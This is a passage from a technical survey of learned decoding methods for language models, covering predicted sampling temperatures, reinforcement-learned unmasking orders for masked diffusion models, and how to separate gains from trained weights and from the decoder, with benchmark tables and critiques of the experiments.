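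Discarding failures adds some information about success, but the heads still learn to imitate successful responses instead of maximising success. Suppose the model chooses method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time, and that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%. Among the successful solutions, 78% use A. Cross-entropy fits this share with a temperature of 0.68, which raises the success rate from 81% to 83%. Always choosing A would raise it to 90%.

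Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the plain loss made the temperature head too conservative, because the reference token is usually the model's most probable one. They therefore ignored the loss at a large, randomly chosen share of these positions, such as 60%. In the example with methods a and b, ignoring 60% of the positions where the reference uses a raises the fitted temperature from 0.68 to 2.5, and the success rate falls to 0.78. A further adjustment gives less weight to tokens with low probability under the model, which keeps the head from predicting very high temperatures. Developers who use this method have to tune the training recipe that determines the temperature instead of tuning the temperature by hand.

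Training can also become unstable when a network predicts the temperature. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) reports that gradients exploded when the predicted temperature was very low and vanished when it was very high. One bad step could push the temperature so high that the network never recovered. Setting a lower limit on the temperature and using a function that grows more slowly than the exponential solved the problem.

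### How much AutoDeco improves on a fixed setting

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 128 samples per problem for the two sampling methods.

| Model | Greedy | Exact sampling | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.50 | 42.59 | 46.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.58 | 34.76 | 37.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.25 | 56.05 | 56.54 |
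| gpt-oss-20B | 51.50 | 56.64 | 58.13 |

AutoDeco had the best average for every model. The heads were trained only on mathematics, but they also helped on four benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The average gains over exact sampling on these benchmarks were 3.4 points for Llama-Nemotron, 1.2 for Qwen3 and 0.8 for gpt-oss. The paper reports a gain of 4.4 points for R1-Distill, but the individual benchmark scores give an average gain of 1.6.

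Exact sampling is a weak baseline for R1-Distill, because the recommended settings for the R1 series give a sharper distribution. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists similar settings for Qwen3's thinking mode (temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95). A user who followed these recommendations would already get some of AutoDeco's benefit. For gpt-oss-20B, exact sampling is the recommended setting, so AutoDeco's gain of 1.5 points in mathematics on that model is the fairest measure of the improvement a user would see.

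Wang, Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDeco with a fixed decoder tuned on the test set. For each task, they searched for the best temperature in steps of 0.1, then kept that temperature and searched for the best top-p in the same way. AutoDeco was within one point of this baseline throughout. They conclude that it beats any tuning a developer could do in practice, since nobody can tune on unseen test questions. But a developer could tune on similar questions from the same task, and the paper does not include that comparison.

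The same result suggests that the heads gain little from varying the temperature within a response. A fixed temperature and top-p for each task did almost as well, although the best values differed greatly between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron, they were temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9 on one mathematics competition, but temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.6 on GPQA. Much of AutoDeco's practical value may therefore come from recognising the kind of task, which helps a service that receives many kinds of question. The gains from the two heads also overlap. On AIME with R1-Distill, either head alone gained 3 to 3.5 points over exact sampling, and both together gained about 3.5.

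AutoDeco improved accuracy without reducing the variety of the samples. With 64 samples per problem, gpt-oss-20B solved 91.55% of problems at least once, up from 89.68% without AutoDeco.

### Decoders trained by reward

Rewarding the finished response avoids the need for reference tokens. An early example is the Adaptive Decoder, which Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, trained at Meta on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B. Its head gives a probability to each temperature in a fixed list. For each prompt, the training program draws several responses at temperatures sampled from the head, scores them, and keeps the best and the worst. It then minimises

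−log σ(β log P(τ_best) − β log P(τ_worst))

where τ_best and τ_worst are the temperatures behind the two responses, P is the probability the head gave them, and β is a constant. This makes the temperatures behind the better response more likely. The head beat every fixed temperature on a range of tasks that included story writing and school mathematics. Another version of the loss includes the token probabilities, so it could train the weights as well, but the experiments kept them frozen.

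*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* uses a check of the final answer instead of preferences. The version described in the first section picks one decoding strategy for the whole response. With a frozen Qwen3-4B on the MATH problems, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed strategy. Each figure has a confidence interval of about 1.2 points. A second version picks one of four temperatures at every token, using the model's hidden state and the number of tokens left before the length limit. It reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for greedy decoding, the best of the four options when used for every token.

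This gain of nearly ten points is far larger than AutoDeco's, and its cause is unclear. The trained policy mostly chose the best fixed option, so the improvement must come from occasionally choosing another at the right moment. A policy given only the entropy of the next-token distribution scored 72.0%, so raising the temperature when the model is uncertain does not explain the gain. Response lengths changed only moderately, and the researchers found no simple rule for when the policy switched. Training became stable only after they removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 0.95.

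The choice of reward matters as much when training a decoder as when training a model's weights. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a network that sets the temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and top-p between 0.8 and 1 at each token. The task was summarization, and the language models, with 2 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, were frozen. The reward combined overlap with a reference summary, length, coverage of the source's longer words, and penalties for repetition and for a missing full stop.

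On scientific articles, the larger model's average reward was 0.353 with the learned decoder, 0.275 at a fixed temperature of 0.3 and 0.220 with greedy decoding. But when the reward measured only overlap, the learned decoder scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature 0.170. The improvement therefore came from the reward's other terms, such as length and repetition. The experiments included no human evaluation or independent measure of summary quality, and no fixed temperature above 0.3. Greedy decoding and low temperatures tend to make small models repeat themselves, so a fixed temperature of 0.7 might have gained much of the same reward.

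### When the weights can change too

A learned temperature may be redundant when the model's weights are trained along with the decoder, rather than frozen. The first section showed this for a single temperature, and it also applies when the temperature depends on the context, because the network could in principle rescale its logits in each context instead. That may be hard in practice, because many language models normalise the last hidden state to a fixed length before computing the logits, which limits how easily the weights can change the scale from one token to the next.

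Drawing the temperature at random can change a distribution in ways that predicting a single temperature cannot. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that drawing a temperature and then a token is the same as drawing the token from a weighted average of several softmax distributions. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the decoder uses temperature 0.5 or 2 with equal chance. The average distribution is 0.628, 0.265 and 0.107. The odds between the first two tokens rise from 2 to 2.37, while the odds between the last two fall from 3 to 2.47. A single temperature can't do this because it either raises both odds or lowers both. The network could still produce the same three probabilities with different logits, so a random temperature only makes such a distribution more convenient to express.

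Top-p can give unwanted tokens a probability of exactly 0, which a softmax over logits cannot do. Training the logits could only push those probabilities close to 0.

Temperature also affects how the weights learn. If the training program samples and differentiates at temperature T, the gradient for each logit has the form given in the previous section, except that it uses the probabilities at temperature T and is divided by T. Lower temperatures thus give larger updates for the same difference in probability. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Temperature check*, using networks that classify images and film reviews. Early in training, halving the temperature had the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Later the runs began to differ, and final accuracy depended strongly on the temperature. The best temperature was often far from 1, although these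 networks could have represented the same functions at temperature 1. Even a redundant temperature can therefore lead training to better weights. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which responses the model samples and learns from.

### A temperature for training only

Temperature Adaptive Meta Policy Optimization (TAMPO), described in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), uses a learned temperature only during training. It keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. At each training step, it draws one temperature, samples responses at that temperature, and updates the model's weights with GRPO. After training, the developer discards the temperature probabilities and keeps the weights.

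Trying all ten temperatures at every step would take ten times as many responses. TAMPO instead finds the temperature at which each existing response would have been most likely. The log-probability of a response is a concave function of 1/T, so it normally has a single peak. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at each of 100 positions. A response that uses the most probable token 78 times, the second 20 times and the third twice is most likely at a temperature of about 0.5, while one with counts of 60, 30 and 10 is most likely at 1.

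The program turns a response's likelihoods at the ten temperatures into shares that sum to 1 and multiplies each share by the response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A correct response with shares of 0.6 for temperature 0.8 and 0.4 for temperature 0.9 then adds 1.04 to the score for 0.8 and 0.69 to the score for 0.9. The program averages these scores over the batch, smooths them over time, and converts them into new probabilities for the temperatures.

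The method therefore favours temperatures that make the current good responses more likely. This differs slightly from the stated aim of finding the temperature that leads to the best model at the end of training. A response that would teach the model something new may be improbable at every temperature.

Dang and colleagues compared TAMPO with other temperature settings by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 39.1%. Training at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 gave 42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%. Raising the temperature gradually from 0.9 to 1.5 gave 42.8%, and TAMPO gave 44.5%. TAMPO's lead over the gradual increase is small and uncertain, because two of the 30 AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 1.7 points.

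TAMPO also has its own settings. With more smoothing over time, its average fell to 41.6%, and with less it fell to 43.6%. Always taking the temperature with the highest score gave 40.9%, worse than every fixed temperature in the comparison. Searching for these settings may take a developer at least as much work as searching for a good fixed temperature.

All the models generated their test responses at temperature 1, so none used a learned decoder during testing, but this fixed temperature affected them differently. A model trained at temperature 1.5 has learned probabilities suited to that temperature, and testing it at 1 sharpens them as much as a temperature of 0.67 would. For a model trained at 0.9, the same test flattens the distribution slightly. Some of the differences between the models may therefore reflect how well a test temperature of 1 happened to suit each one.

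### Introspective LLM

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* presents Introspective LLM, which trains a temperature policy and a token policy together and keeps both in use. The probability of a response y together with its temperatures τ is

π(y, τ | x) = ∏ₜ π_φ(τₜ | hₜ, τₜ₋₁) · π_θ(yₜ | hₜ, τₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, φ stands for the weights of the temperature head and θ for those of the language model. Training maximises the expected reward over both φ and θ. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

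The head outputs three numbers at each step. One is the probability of changing the temperature, and the other two are the shape parameters of a Beta distribution. If the program keeps the temperature, τₜ equals τₜ₋₁. Otherwise, it draws a value z between 0 and 1 from the Beta distribution and sets τₜ to 0.6 + 0.9z, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.5. At the start of training, the program changes the temperature half the time, and every value in the range is equally likely. If the head later learns to output shape parameters of 5 and 2, z averages 0.71 and the new temperature averages 1.24.

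One training iteration has four steps:

1. Generate eight responses to each prompt, starting from a temperature of 1. Record every token, every decision to keep or change the temperature, and every temperature.
2. Check the final answers and compute each response's advantage within its group of eight, as in GRPO.
3. Update the language model while holding the recorded temperatures fixed. The program divides the logits by these temperatures, which avoids the temperature mismatch described in the previous section.
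4. Update the temperature head while holding the recorded tokens fixed, using the same advantages. A correct answer makes all the temperature decisions behind it more likely.

The split works because the logarithm of the product above is a sum, with one part for temperatures and one for tokens. The head takes the model's hidden states as input, so an update to the language model also changes which temperatures the head will choose. The token update ignores this effect. It also gives more weight to tokens sampled at low temperatures, because the gradient contains a factor of 1/T, which is 2.5 times as large at temperature 0.6 as at 1.5.

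Giving every decision in a response the same credit makes the training signal noisy. If two of eight responses are correct, each temperature choice in a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, whether or not it helped. A response may have hundreds of tokens. The option to keep the current temperature reduces the number of random draws.

### Results on Qwen3-4B-Base

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems. Average accuracy covers six mathematics benchmarks and pass@8 covers three of them.

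| Training method | Average accuracy | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.38 | 59.63 |
| GRPO, temperature 0.6 | 37.63 | 67.97 |
| GRPO, temperature 1.0 | 38.50 | 68.44 |
| GRPO, temperature 1.2 | 39.60 | 68.17 |
| GRPO, temperature falling within each response | 39.66 | 68.79 |
| TAMPO | 38.83 | 69.21 |
| Introspective LLM | 40.91 | 73.50 |

Introspective LLM beat the best fixed temperature by 1.3 points in accuracy and 5.1 points in pass@8. TAMPO was less accurate than a fixed temperature of 1.2, in contrast to its original results. However, this version drew temperatures from a wider part of the learned distribution than in the setting Dang and colleagues found best.

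*Look Inward to Explore Outward* reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so the variation across runs is unknown. The gap of 5.1 points in pass@8 corresponds to two more of the 30 AIME problems, three more of the 40 in AMC23, and five more of the 500 in MATH-500. Because the average weights the three benchmarks equally, the five additional problems from AIME and AMC23 account for more than 90% of the gap. AIME also supplies more than half of the gain in average accuracy. Omni-MATH has over 4,000 problems, so its rise in accuracy from 24.35% to 25.34% is better evidence of a real but modest improvement. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain in average accuracy, from 29.36% to 30.47%.

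Two simpler versions show that the design of the temperature policy matters. The next table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500, with the fixed temperature of 1.2 for comparison.

| Temperature policy | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.2 | 37.16 | 48.83 |
| One learned temperature per prompt | 35.91 | 49.42 |
| A new learned temperature at every token | 37.84 | 47.87 |
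| Learned choice to keep or change | 38.72 | 50.80 |

Only the version that can either keep or change the temperature beat a well-chosen fixed temperature on both models. Each of the simpler versions did worse than the fixed temperature on one of the two, so learning the temperature does not guarantee an improvement.

The learned temperatures tend to fall over the course of a response, are higher on harder problems, and rise at words such as "assume" and "consider", where a solution can take a new direction. During training, the average temperature rose, fell and rose again, which the paper interprets as phases of exploration, consolidation and renewed diversity. Because logits and temperature can offset each other, the last rise may instead have compensated for logits that had grown. Entropy after temperature scaling would be a better measure of exploration, and by that measure the model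 did explore more early in training than a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Exploration in training and decoding in use

A learned temperature can help by giving the model better responses to learn from, or by giving users better samples from the finished model. The experiments differ in which of these effects they can measure.

| System | Are the model's weights trained? | Is the learned decoder kept in use? | Possible source of a gain |
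|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Decoder | No | Yes | Decoding |
| AutoDeco | No | Yes | Decoding |
| *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* | No | Yes | Decoding |
| PPO decoder for summaries | No | Yes | Decoding |
| TAMPO | Yes | No | Weights |
| Introspective LLM | Yes | Yes | Either |

In the Introspective LLM comparison, each model generated its test responses with the temperature strategy it was trained with. The model trained at temperature 1.2 was also tested at 1.2, and Introspective LLM used its learned head. The 1.3-point difference could therefore come from better weights, a better decoder or both. A fixed-temperature model might also have scored higher at a lower test temperature, since low temperatures often improve single-sample accuracy.

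Some of the evidence suggests better training. Introspective LLM earned higher rewards than ordinary GRPO during training, and its responses grew to be 30–40% longer, which the researchers attribute to more thorough reasoning. If they are right, at least part of the improvement is in the model's weights. However, the longer responses also use more computation per question.

A fair test would switch off the head after training and choose a new fixed temperature for the weights on separate validation problems. It would choose a temperature for the GRPO models in the same way. The weights have adapted to the temperatures that the head supplied, so sampling from them at temperature 1 could make them look worse than they are. If Introspective LLM kept its lead, a developer could use the head during training and discard it afterwards, as with TAMPO. If the lead disappeared, the developer would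 have to keep the head, and training a head on a finished model, which takes less compute, might work just as well. Both Wang, Ma and colleagues and *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* name joint training with the base model as future work, so neither has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

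## Learning the order of generation in masked diffusion models

The language models discussed so far generate text from left to right, so their decoders only choose the next token. A masked diffusion language model can fill in the positions of its answer in any order, and can fill several at once. Its decoder therefore also chooses which positions to fill at each step and how many, and researchers have trained these choices much as others trained the temperature of left-to-right models.

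### Filling in hidden tokens

Generation starts from the prompt, followed by a fixed number of mask tokens (often 256) that stand for the answer. At each step the network reads the whole sequence and computes a separate probability distribution for every masked position. The decoder picks some of these positions, fills them with tokens from their distributions, and runs the network again on the result. Most decoders never revise a token after revealing it. A 256-token answer takes 256 steps at one token per step and 32 at eight tokens per step. Much of the research uses two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

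Revealing several tokens at once can produce mismatched tokens because the model predicts each position separately. Suppose two hidden tokens name a city, and the model gives "New York" a probability of 0.4, "San Diego" 0.35 and "San Jose" 0.25. The most probable first token is "San" (0.6), and the most probable second token is "York" (0.4). A decoder that picks the most probable token for both positions at once writes "San York", which has a probability of zero under the model. Sampling both positions at once produces a mismatched pair 48% of the time.

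Filling one position at a time avoids mismatched pairs, but the order can change the answer. If the decoder always takes the most probable token, starting with the first position gives "San Diego" and starting with the second gives "New York". With random sampling, the order doesn't affect how likely each answer is, if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Learning to Couple* (2026) changes the model instead, so that it represents a joint distribution over all the hidden tokens.

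Common decoders rank positions by confidence, the probability of the most probable token at each position. Fast-dLLM, a widely used decoder, reveals every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Many systems also split the answer into blocks of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens, and finish one block before starting the next.

### Random masks in training

Standard training hides a random share of the tokens in a text and teaches the network to predict them. This prepares the network for every pattern of masks. A 20-token text has about a million patterns, but a decoder that reveals one token at a time passes through only 20 of them in a single run. If the decoder reveals the tokens the network is most confident about first, some patterns become far more likely than others.

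The mismatch would not matter for a perfect model, which would predict correctly from any pattern. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (Peng, Bezemek and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can matter for an imperfect one. Standard training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training text, but this bound assumes a decoder that picks positions at random. If the decoder instead starts with the positions where the model is most confident, the true log-probability can fall below the bound, so a better training loss no longer guarantees better output. RLHF has a similar mismatch between the decoder assumed in training and the one that produces text for users.

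### A learned unmasking policy

Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, freeze the language model and use reinforcement learning to train a small network, the unmasking policy, that decides which positions to reveal. They describe decoding as a series of decisions:

- The state is the prompt and the partly filled answer.
- The action is a yes or no for each masked position.
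- The frozen language model then fills the chosen positions with its most probable tokens, which gives the next state.
- The reward comes at the end and equals r · (1 − n/T)^α, where r measures correctness, n is the number of steps taken, T is the maximum number of steps, and α sets the price of time.

With a maximum of 256 steps and α = 1, a correct answer earns 0.75 after 64 steps and 0.95 after 12. With α = 10, these rewards fall to 0.06 and 0.62 respectively, so speed matters far more. A wrong answer earns nothing, however fast it is. When the researchers subtracted a time penalty instead of using a multiplicative one, the policy learned to reveal all the tokens at once, because a fast wrong answer then scored higher than a slow one.

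The policy is a one-layer transformer with less than 0.01% of the language model's parameter count. It receives the confidence at each position, a list of the positions still masked, and the step number, but not the tokens. It outputs a probability of revealing each position, and the program samples each decision independently. Training used GRPO on about 15,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

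With blocks of 32 tokens, the learned policy matched Fast-dLLM at most speeds and beat it only at around ten steps per answer. Without blocks, it had a clearer advantage at high speed. On GSM8K it reached about 50% accuracy in about 12 steps, while the confidence rules reached at most 30%, with or without blocks. With more steps, policies trained without blocks did worse than those trained with them, although they could in principle have learned to work in blocks. Adding examples from block decoding to the training data raised accuracy without blocks to about 80%, close to the best result with blocks, but made training unstable.

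A learned policy is also less flexible than a threshold. Policies trained on LLaDA worked nearly as well on Dream, but policies trained on mathematics did worse than Fast-dLLM on programming. Developers also cannot easily set the speed with α, because every value from 4 upwards gave a policy that behaved like the one for α = 3 or α = 10. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by a constant after training gave smoother control over speed.

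### When a correct token comes too early

Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, train the policy by imitation instead of reward. They run Fast-dLLM on training problems and train a small network to identify the tokens that Fast-dLLM could have revealed sooner. Revealing a token as soon as the model's prediction matches the final text, which is the obvious rule, can alter later predictions because even a correct token changes the model's input at the next step.

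The stricter rule allows a group of tokens only if revealing them together leads directly to a later state of the original run. This test rejected 28.7% of the predictions that the obvious rule accepted. Leaving the original path does not always lead to a wrong answer, but policies trained with the stricter rule were more accurate for the same number of steps, mainly when there were few steps.

Jazbec and colleagues found that a policy using the model's hidden states did worse than one using confidence, but the hidden-state policy was also about a thousand times larger. Sakurai and colleagues held the rest of the policy network fixed and found that the two inputs work well together. A policy with both inputs needed 42.1 steps to reach 98% of the accuracy of decoding one token at a time on GSM8K, compared with 52.9 for a policy with confidence alone.

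The policy takes about 1.5 milliseconds per step, so it saves time once it removes about 10% of the steps. At the same accuracy target, the policy generated 331 tokens per second and Fast-dLLM 232. When both reused stored computations for the prompt, Fast-dLLM was faster, at 276 tokens per second against 249. On MATH-500, the policy never reached the 98% target, while Fast-dLLM exceeded 100% by taking more steps. A learned policy is therefore most useful to developers who can accept a small loss of accuracy.

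### Training the model for a given order

Peng and colleagues take the reverse approach and train the language model for a decoder that reveals confident positions first. They keep the random masks but multiply the loss on each hidden token by 1 + c·w, where c is a constant and w is the token's weight. The weights sum to 1 and are largest where the model is most confident. If c is 1 and three hidden tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their losses are multiplied by 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1.

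After this training, a model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 20.8% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 18.5% after standard training. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 38.4% instead of 31.1%. On MBPP, the share solved with ten attempts rose from 32.6% to 38.4%, but the share solved in one attempt fell from 17.6% to 16.7%. For a model that generates proteins, the share of sequences that another program predicted would fold well also rose, from 42% to 59%.

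Some of the gain may come from sharper predictions rather than from the order. The weight depends on the model's confidence in the true token, so tokens to which the model already assigns high probability count more. This should sharpen its predictions, as lowering the temperature does. But sharpening alone would not easily explain why pass@10 improved more than pass@1.

*Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) changes which tokens are masked during training. The method starts from a fully masked text and uses a rule based on the current model's confidence to select which positions to reveal, but fills them with the true tokens from the training text. Every state along the way becomes a training example. The selection depends only on the tokens already revealed, so it adds no information about the hidden ones, and the ideal predictions stay the same as in standard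 training. A model with 125 million parameters reached the same accuracy in up to 2.3 times fewer training iterations. This shortens training, but does not show that the finished model would be better.

### Training the model and the order together

*Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between training one part and training both. Its unmasking policy has about 50,000 parameters and learns to give higher probability to positions where the model's loss is low. Joint training also weights the model's loss on each hidden token by 1 + q, where q is the policy's probability of choosing that position. Because q depends only on the visible tokens, this weighting avoids the sharpening described above. The method needs example texts but no reward.

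The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for Sudoku and 3-SAT (a logic problem), and a predicted quality score for protein structures. The puzzle models had 6 million parameters and the protein model had 150 million.

| Trained part | Sudoku | 3-SAT | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, best fixed order | 91.53 | 88.33 | 82.20 |
| Model only, for the better of two fixed orders | 90.23 | 88.80 | 82.85 |
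| Unmasking policy only | 93.75 | 89.00 | 83.85 |
| Both | 93.52 | 90.57 | 84.94 |

On Sudoku, training the model as well as the order policy added nothing to the gain from the learned order. On 3-SAT, the policy alone added 0.7 points, and joint training added another 1.6. On proteins, joint training added 1.1 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The decoders in this table add random noise to the ranking of positions. Without the noise, the plain confidence rule solved far more Sudoku puzzles and beat the best fixed order in the table, so the learned order's advantage over a well-chosen decoder may be smaller than 2.2 points.

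*DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train LLaDA-8B and its decoder on mathematics and planning puzzles. The decoder reveals as many of the most certain positions as it can while their total entropy stays below a threshold. If the three most certain positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 reveals two of them. A small added layer sets the threshold for each prompt. Training treats the threshold as an extra token at the start of the response, so the same reward trains both the language model and the added layer.

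| Task | Accuracy, model only | Steps, model only | Accuracy, both | Steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 32.23 | 141 | 37.16 | 57 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.27 | 39 | 51.17 | 30 |
| GSM8K | 83.47 | 58 | 84.00 | 44 |

Joint training was more accurate and faster on every task. However, these results compare the best checkpoints from each method, and no run trained the threshold alone. In Zhao and colleagues' plot of accuracy against steps for Countdown, the model-only run was tested with a different decoder from the one it trained with. Some of the joint model's advantage on that task may therefore come from training with the decoder used in the test, which a fixed threshold would also have allowed.

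The effects of the two parts are even harder to separate in other methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, trained LLaDA-8B together with a module that ranks the masked positions and reveals a fixed number per step. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points on GSM8K and 19.5 on HumanEval, but these gains combine the effects of both parts. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also includes the choice of positions in its training objective. With 256-token answers, its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 84.9% when each step revealed eight positions instead of two.

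*Co-GRPO* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trains a masked diffusion model that generates images from text together with its decoder settings, which include the temperature and the share of the image to keep masked at each step. On ImageReward, an automatic score for how much people would like an image, the original model scored 0.942. Training only the model raised this to 1.014, and training both the model and the decoder raised it to 1.122. ImageReward was also part of the training reward, but the score on a separate test of how well images match their prompts rose too, from 0.47 to 0.55. There was again no run that trained only the decoder.

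The image experiments also suggest that it is better to train the model and the decoder network alternately. Updating both at once gave a score of 1.031, hardly better than training the model alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to instability, because the small decoder network strongly affects the images while the model is still changing.

### How far the order departs from left to right

A model that can write in any order may still write much as a left-to-right model would. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, tested this on Python problems with several 7-billion-parameter models. For each program generated with confidence-based decoding, they found the most similar of 32 programs that the same model had written strictly from left to right. They measured similarity by comparing the programs' syntax trees, which represent structures such as loops and branches.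 Programs from confidence-based decoding had much closer matches than programs written in random order. This comparison covers only the finished programs, so the order of the steps may have differed more.

The proposed cause is positional uncertainty. A model may assign a 90% probability to the line "return False" appearing somewhere in a program, but if that probability is spread evenly over three places, each gets only 0.3. The decoder then picks an obvious next token with a confidence of 0.6 instead, and such tokens usually continue existing text.

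Learned policies have not clearly moved away from left-to-right generation. When Jazbec and colleagues removed the blocks, Fast-dLLM tended to fill in the end of the answer first, because LLaDA's confidence is unreliable for the padding after the answer. The policy trained with examples from block decoding instead revealed earlier positions first, on average. Learning thus moved the order closer to left to right, although the training examples already favoured that order.

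Changing only the order also made little difference to ordinary text. Mohamud and colleagues trained a policy to choose the order in which a frozen LLaDA-8B reveals tokens, one per step. HumanEval accuracy stayed at 34.15%, and summaries improved slightly. The score on the question-answering test CoQA fell from 80.48 to 78.83. But the much smaller Sudoku model solved 7% of puzzles in random order and 94% in the learned order. For language, most of the benefit of a learned policy has so far come from deciding how many tokens to reveal at once.

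*From Interface to Inference* proposes changing the model to make other generation orders practical. One version can insert tokens between those already written, so it can write "return False" before fixing the line's exact position. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way moved back and forth between parts of a program. It solved more HumanEval problems within 16 attempts than the model it was built from, though the two performed about equally overall.

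## Telling gains in the weights from gains in the decoder

Introspective LLM, DiFFPO and Co-GRPO each changed both a model's weights and its decoder, but none of the three experiments included every run needed to separate the two effects. Separating them requires testing every model with every decoder. A fair comparison also has to account for how much compute each decoder uses and how the developer chose its settings.

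### Crossing models with decoders

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, a model solves every problem with probability 0.40 per attempt. After training, it solves half of the problems with probability 0.90 and never solves the rest. The decoders are a single sample and best-of-4 with a perfect verifier.

| | One sample | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.87 |
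| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training helps a little with one sample but hurts a lot with best-of-4, because extra attempts are useless on problems the model never solves. A developer who tests only the untrained model with one sample and the trained model with best-of-4 sees a gain of 0.10. Any split of that gain between the weights and the decoder is arbitrary, because it depends on which changes first. If the weights change first, each adds 0.05. If the decoder changes first, it adds 0.47 and the new weights then take away 0.37.

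Two scores in the same column share a decoder, so their difference comes from the weights. InfAlign's inference-time win rate is a comparison of this kind. Two scores in the same row compare decoders, which use different amounts of compute. Best-of-4 generates four responses, so a fair comparison would be with a decoder that also generates four, such as a majority vote. Compute can also differ within a column, because training often changes the length of responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained Qwen3-4B generated 6,504 tokens per AIME response and the untrained one 3,248, so giving both models the same number of attempts gave the trained model about twice as many tokens.

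Each cell also needs its own settings, tuned on problems outside the test set. If a developer tries ten temperatures on the test problems and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck, as it was for AutoDeco's fixed baseline. Tuning the settings for only one of the two models biases the comparison in that model's favour.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports results with and without training, and with and without the decoder. The decoder uses 16 candidates to sample from the sharpened response distribution p^α described in the first section, and adds 12.4 points for the untrained model. Training the model to imitate that distribution adds 11.6 points with a single generation. Running the decoder on the trained model adds only 1.6 more, so the two changes together gain 13.2 points, less than the 24 points their separate gains add up to. A reader who saw only the result for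 the trained model with one sample, or only the result for the untrained model with the decoder, would have attributed the whole gain to one change.

### Training against the best tested decoder

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, compared training against a tuned decoder on nine models. Their training method, SePT, uses no reward. The model answers mathematics questions at a low sampling temperature and trains on its own answers, right or wrong, at temperature 1. The updated model then generates the next batch of answers. The sampling temperature rises to 1 over the first two of three passes through the questions.

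In theory, this training could be redundant. If the network perfectly fitted answers sampled at temperature 0.6 in every context, it would only reproduce the model from before this training, sampled at that temperature. A real network uses the same weights in all contexts, so learning from one response also changes its predictions in other contexts, which can make them better or worse.

The baseline is therefore the untrained model at its best temperature. Li and colleagues tried temperatures in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest average of pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives this average for five of the nine models. Li and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

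| Starting model | Untrained, temperature 1 | Untrained, best temperature | Trained, temperature 1 | Trained minus best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.7 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6 | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 43.4 | 46.3 | 47.0 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.9 | 38.9 | 37.8 | −1.2 |

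When everything is sampled at temperature 1, training seems to help all five models. Qwen3-8B-Base gains 9.2 points in that comparison, but 8.3 of them can be had by lowering the temperature alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an apparent gain of 3.9 points becomes a small loss after accounting for temperature. Only the two Qwen2.5 models at the top of the table have gains whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

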